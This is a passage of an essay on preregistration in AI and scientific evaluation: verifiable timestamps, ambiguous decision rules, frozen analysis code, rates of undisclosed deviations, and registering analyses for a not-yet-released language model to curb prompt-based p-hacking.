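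Many AI researchers keep their plans in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project's files. Each saved version, or commit, has an identifier computed from the files and the previous commit's identifier, so altering an old version changes every later identifier. But the person saving a commit can set its date, and can rebuild the whole history with new dates before sharing it. Researchers can show that the history existed by a certain date by posting its latest identifier somewhere with an outside timestamp. Singh gives a commit identifier for the audit's registration and a hash for its list of claims. Readers can use these to confirm that the released files match, but the registration date of 15 July 2026 comes from the project's own repository.

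A public plan can also be impossible to check. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 38 plans behind papers that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They required each plan to be permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, held by a third party and easy to identify as the final version. Four plans failed, mostly because nobody could tell which document was final. Another seven lacked basic details, and six of those included no statistical analysis.

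### A model list published after the analysis

Nicolaysen's benchmark of Norwegian law shows the difference between an outside record and a self-kept one. The preregistration of the first run left the choice of models open but required Nicolaysen to publish a list of them before any result. Nicolaysen saved the list locally before the first run and published it a day later, after running and analysing all five models.

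| Time (UTC), 16 October 2026 unless stated | Event | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| 16:18:04 | Nicolaysen publishes the preregistration | Zenodo |
| 16:30:44 | Nicolaysen saves the model list | Nicolaysen |
| 16:30:54 | A first pilot attempt starts and fails | Nicolaysen |
| 16:31:39 | The first answered pilot request | Nicolaysen |
| 16:45:40 | The main runs start | Nicolaysen |
| 17 October | Nicolaysen publishes the model list | Zenodo |

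A late list matters because the choice of models can decide the result. A researcher could run ten models, keep the five that fit the hypothesis and list only those. Nicolaysen had not stated a criterion for choosing models, so readers also could not check the list against one. The local commit is evidence that the models were not selected after the results were known, but only as far as readers trust its date.

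The published list also differs from the saved one in two rows. Nicolaysen changed how the two Norwegian models received their prompts, in one case after discarding a run of 109 questions. These changes could not affect the test of the main hypothesis, about outdated answers, because that test requires a model's training cutoff and neither model has a published one.

Nicolaysen reported the late publication as a deviation and released the commit history. For the second run, which produced the "supported" verdict discussed earlier, Nicolaysen stated a criterion for choosing models and published the registration before calling any of them.

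### A clause with two readings

Even a rule with a reliable date leaves room for choice if its wording is ambiguous. In the audit of compressed models, Singh asked whether developers who claimed equivalence had tested enough questions. The answer depends heavily on the margin, which the registered plan set at 2 points "(and at the claim's own margin when it states one)". The plan also called the unfavourable verdict "underpowered for its own assertion", which seems to refer to the developer's standard rather than Singh's.

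| Step | Margin | Claims below the planning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 2 points for every claim | 1 |
| Singh rereads the clause | The largest difference each source reported | 5 |
| Singh sets aside the paper on AWQ, whose evidence does not fit the formula | The largest difference each source reported | 4 |
| Singh withdraws the second reading | 2 points for every claim | 1 |

The figure of four was public for ten days before Singh withdrew it. The clause applies to a source's margin only "when it states one", and no source had stated one. Singh had instead used the differences that developers measured, which are results and not limits chosen beforehand.

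If a developer uses the observed difference between a compressed model and its original as the margin, the test absurdly needs more questions the better the compressed model does. Suppose the difference is 0.15 points and the two models disagree on 4.8% of questions. The planning formula requires 742 questions for a margin of 2 points, but about 132,000 for a margin of 0.15. If the two scores were identical, the margin would be zero and no test would be large enough.

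Singh adopted the second reading after seeing the first count, and in a paper about weak evidence, five is a more striking headline result than one. Preregistration is supposed to remove the freedom to choose a reading after seeing results, but registration alone did not prevent the error. There is no sign of bad faith, since Singh reported every count in order, explained each change and released the results under all the readings.

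Clearer wording would probably have prevented it: "The verdict uses a margin of 2 points for every claim. If a source stated in advance the largest loss it would accept, we will also report the result at that margin." Researchers can also test a draft rule on invented cases before registering it. A source with a small measured difference and no stated margin would have exposed this ambiguity. Testing would also have shown that another phrase in the plan, "the two probe-tagged cells", could mean two comparisons or all 99 comparisons from the two pairs of models involved.

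### Freezing the code and writing it twice

Researchers can avoid many disputes about wording by registering the analysis code with the plan. Nicolaysen named an analysis program in the registration and then used it unchanged. Before running any model, Nicolaysen tested the scoring program on 49 awkward answer formats and 800 invented answers, and checked that it gave the correct answers full marks.

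Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, froze a rule for deciding whether a change to a small coding agent is an improvement. Its test compares two versions of the agent on the same tasks and groups tasks from the same software project, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen simulated the rule's behaviour before using it. AI agents wrote the code, and separate AI agents re-implemented or reran the work to look for errors, though Nguyen makes clear this was not human review.

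Three changes to the agent looked promising in a first screening, and Nguyen then tested each once on new tasks. Two produced no improvement. The third raised the share of solved tasks by 4.10 percentage points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0405. The frozen rule set the limit at 0.025, so the verdict was "not confirmed". Without that rule, a researcher could have used the more common limit of 0.05 and reported a success.

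Code can also be wrong, and freezing it preserves the mistake. Singh nearly reused a function that calculates sample sizes for detecting a difference. Reusing it would have raised every sample size for equivalence by about 27% without any error message.

Singh's check of ten comparisons, using a new program written from the registered definitions, revealed a more serious mistake. All 262 figures matched, but the original program had skipped a registered step. If two models' records did not match, the plan required trying earlier records, but the program tried only the newest. The program also misread a newer file format. Correcting both mistakes increased the number of comparisons from 1,155 to 1,707. In the leaderboard records, the share with a detectable difference rose from 17.5% to 26.5%.

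Rerunning the original program would have reproduced every figure without revealing the problem. Singh made the repair after seeing results, but had little freedom in how to make it because the registered text already specified the missing step. A registration that includes both text and code should therefore state which takes precedence if they differ.

### How often researchers follow their plans

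Claesen and colleagues compared the 27 plans that had enough detail with the published studies. Two studies followed the plan completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the paper did not fully disclose. These were the most common places for a deviation:

| Part of the plan | No deviation | All deviations disclosed | Undisclosed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
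| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Many deviations were minor. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and disclosed the error. The papers date from 2015 to 2017, when few psychologists had experience with preregistration, so later studies may do better. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* used the same method and found that four manuscripts, 28% of its sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every deviation. That sample is too small to show an improvement.

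In medicine, the best-studied deviation is outcome switching. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* defines it as a mismatch between the outcomes researchers specified in advance and those they report. They may drop a registered main outcome, measure it at a different time, or add a new one. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, none of the eight outcomes in the protocol favoured the drug. The researchers introduced 19 new measures after the first analysis, and four of those favoured it.

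*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a main outcome. Results varied so much between articles that a new one could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%. The estimate includes disclosed discrepancies and studies registered late, because many of the articles did not separate these.

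Two narrower reviews suggest that disclosure is rare. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found switched outcomes in 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 of those justified the change. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found switched outcomes in 23 of 101 trials, and none mentioned the change. The reviewers could judge the effect of the switch in 16 of the 23, and it favoured a significant result in six. So some switching makes results look better, but much of it may be carelessness. Nearly half of the colorectal cancer trials had also registered late.

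Deviating from the registered plan can be the right decision, for example when the data violate an assumption of the planned test, but it is a problem if readers don't know about it. Singh's registrations usefully include a section of dated amendments, each of which records whether Singh had seen results before deciding. If a deviation affects a decision rule, researchers should also report the verdict under the original plan.

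Comparing a paper with its registered plan is slow, and few peer reviewers do it. In a trial at medical journals, giving reviewers information about each study's registration made no detectable difference. AI may make such checks easy enough to be routine. RegCheck, a tool by Cummins (2026), extracts matching passages from a registration and a paper, judges whether they are consistent and highlights the text so that a person can check. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans*, a working paper by Clemens and Mahajan (2026), examines the same use of AI in economics.

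AI systems have become very good at a related task, finding errors in policy research. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), the best models found five in six errors in February 2026, and by July one model found 99%. Vague plans will remain an obstacle, though, because no tool can recover a decision that the researcher never wrote down. Claesen and colleagues had trouble mainly because plans and papers often lacked the detail needed to compare them fairly.

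### Whether preregistration improves results

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. If preregistration curbs selective analysis, the preregistered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects. They did neither, and they had just as many statistical errors. They did have larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed.

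Conway cited this comparison in an earlier attack on preregistration, then asked its defenders for their best evidence. In *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, Conway (2026) now accepts that preregistration can serve a small but important function, but rejects the idea that it should be central to psychology. Conway argues that its supporters exaggerate the replication crisis and have not shown that preregistration does what they claim. Conway also objects to dismissing hundreds of older studies because of one preregistered failure to replicate. That objection seems fair, since a preregistered study can still be small or badly designed.

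The defenders can also point to three earlier comparisons, cited by van den Akker and colleagues, that found fewer positive results in preregistered psychology studies. In one, the share was 44%, compared with 96% in ordinary papers. But that study looked only at registered reports, and the other two included some, so the journals' promise to publish such reports may explain part of the gap. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found significant results in 21 of 26 preregistered studies (81%) and in 475 of 489 others (97%).

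One of the most optimistic results on preregistration comes from a project, cited in *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, in which 86% of new findings replicated when researchers used preregistration and other good practices. The journal retracted the project's paper in 2024, partly because its authors had said they preregistered analyses when they had not.

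The 193 pairs are strong evidence that a badge alone does not guarantee less selective analysis, but weaker evidence that preregistration has no effect. Larger samples detect more real effects, so preregistered studies could report fewer false findings and still have as many positive results. The comparison also does not measure whether researchers followed their plans, and work by Claesen and colleagues suggests that many did not.

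A specific, dated plan helps someone reading a single comparison of AI systems judge whether the researcher chose the rule to suit the result, provided the reader opens the plan. This is true even if preregistration has done little for psychology as a whole.

### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Registration protects less against selective analysis when a researcher can try out a language model in private before filing the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy. The team, from Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon, describes a procedure that works as follows:

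1. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis using current models.
2. The researcher registers them, along with criteria for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model.

The criteria have to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new model qualifies. The registration also has to state when the researcher may discard a model, for example when more than half of its answers are unreadable.

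Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to spot AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The team ran 20 models from four companies with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the team checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

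| Task | True value | Counts as a false effect | False effects | Blocked by the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews written by AI | 0% | 3% or more | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Share of pairs with fewer calories on day 2 | 50% | 53% or more | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They also followed their own procedure by registering on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on Grok.

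These percentages are easier to interpret next to the share of all results that showed no false effect. For the food diaries, that share was 140 of 184 valid results, or 76%, calculated from the team's published results. A combination that had just produced a false effect was therefore about as likely as any other to show no false effect on the next model. The procedure removed nearly all the advantage of searching for a favourable prompt, as intended. False effects still got through about a quarter of the time because the 53% threshold is lenient. A conventional one-sided test on 100 pairs would require 59%, and only two of the 44 false effects reached that.

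For the peer reviews, 88% of all results showed no false effect, compared with the 74% that the next model blocked, so some of the advantage carried over. Four of the six cases that model did not block used prompts that presented ten reviews at a time. Waiting for a new model does not help if a prompt misleads most models in the same way.

A researcher who registered the most promising combination would still have failed at least 60% of the time. Real effects held up on a new model about as well as in a repeat on the same model. The average wait for a new model was only two weeks.

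A researcher could get around the procedure by filing many registrations and publishing only the one that works, since registries often let researchers keep plans private for a while. If each of 11 registrations had an independent 24% chance of producing a false effect, at least one would produce one about 95% of the time. Reviewers would need to ask for every registration on the same question, much as drug regulators ask for failed equivalence studies.

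The procedure does not suit a comparison of two named systems, because a company choosing between A and B learns little from a test of C. But Cochran could have used it to choose the judge, by registering that the first eligible model released after a given date would score the wiki's answers. Nobody could then have tuned the scoring instructions to that judge. Nobody would have known yet how well the new judge agreed with people either, so the registration would also have needed a check against human grades.

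### What registration cannot catch

Researchers can follow a plan exactly and still use faulty materials. Nicolaysen locked the set of 916 legal questions four times, reopening it after each of the first three locks because of errors in the dates or answers. Five questions with wrong answers remained after the final lock, but Nicolaysen found them before running any model and listed them as exclusions in the registration.

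Much later, Cochran found a mistake in the unregistered citation scorer by comparing it with two human annotators, who agreed with it on only 50 to 54 of 100 claims. The scorer had read shortened passages, and the wiki's large lead became a deficit once the scorer read them in full. The corrected scorer still failed its check, and Cochran no longer claims that either the wiki or the original retrieval system has better-supported citations.

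Registering the scoring script with the rest of the plan would not have prevented this. Cochran would have followed the plan exactly and still found the same false lead, and readers would have had more reason to believe it. A second programmer working from a written description might have caught the error, because the purpose of the measure gives no reason to cut passages short. Cochran could also have tested the script on a claim whose only support was in the last sentence of a long passage.
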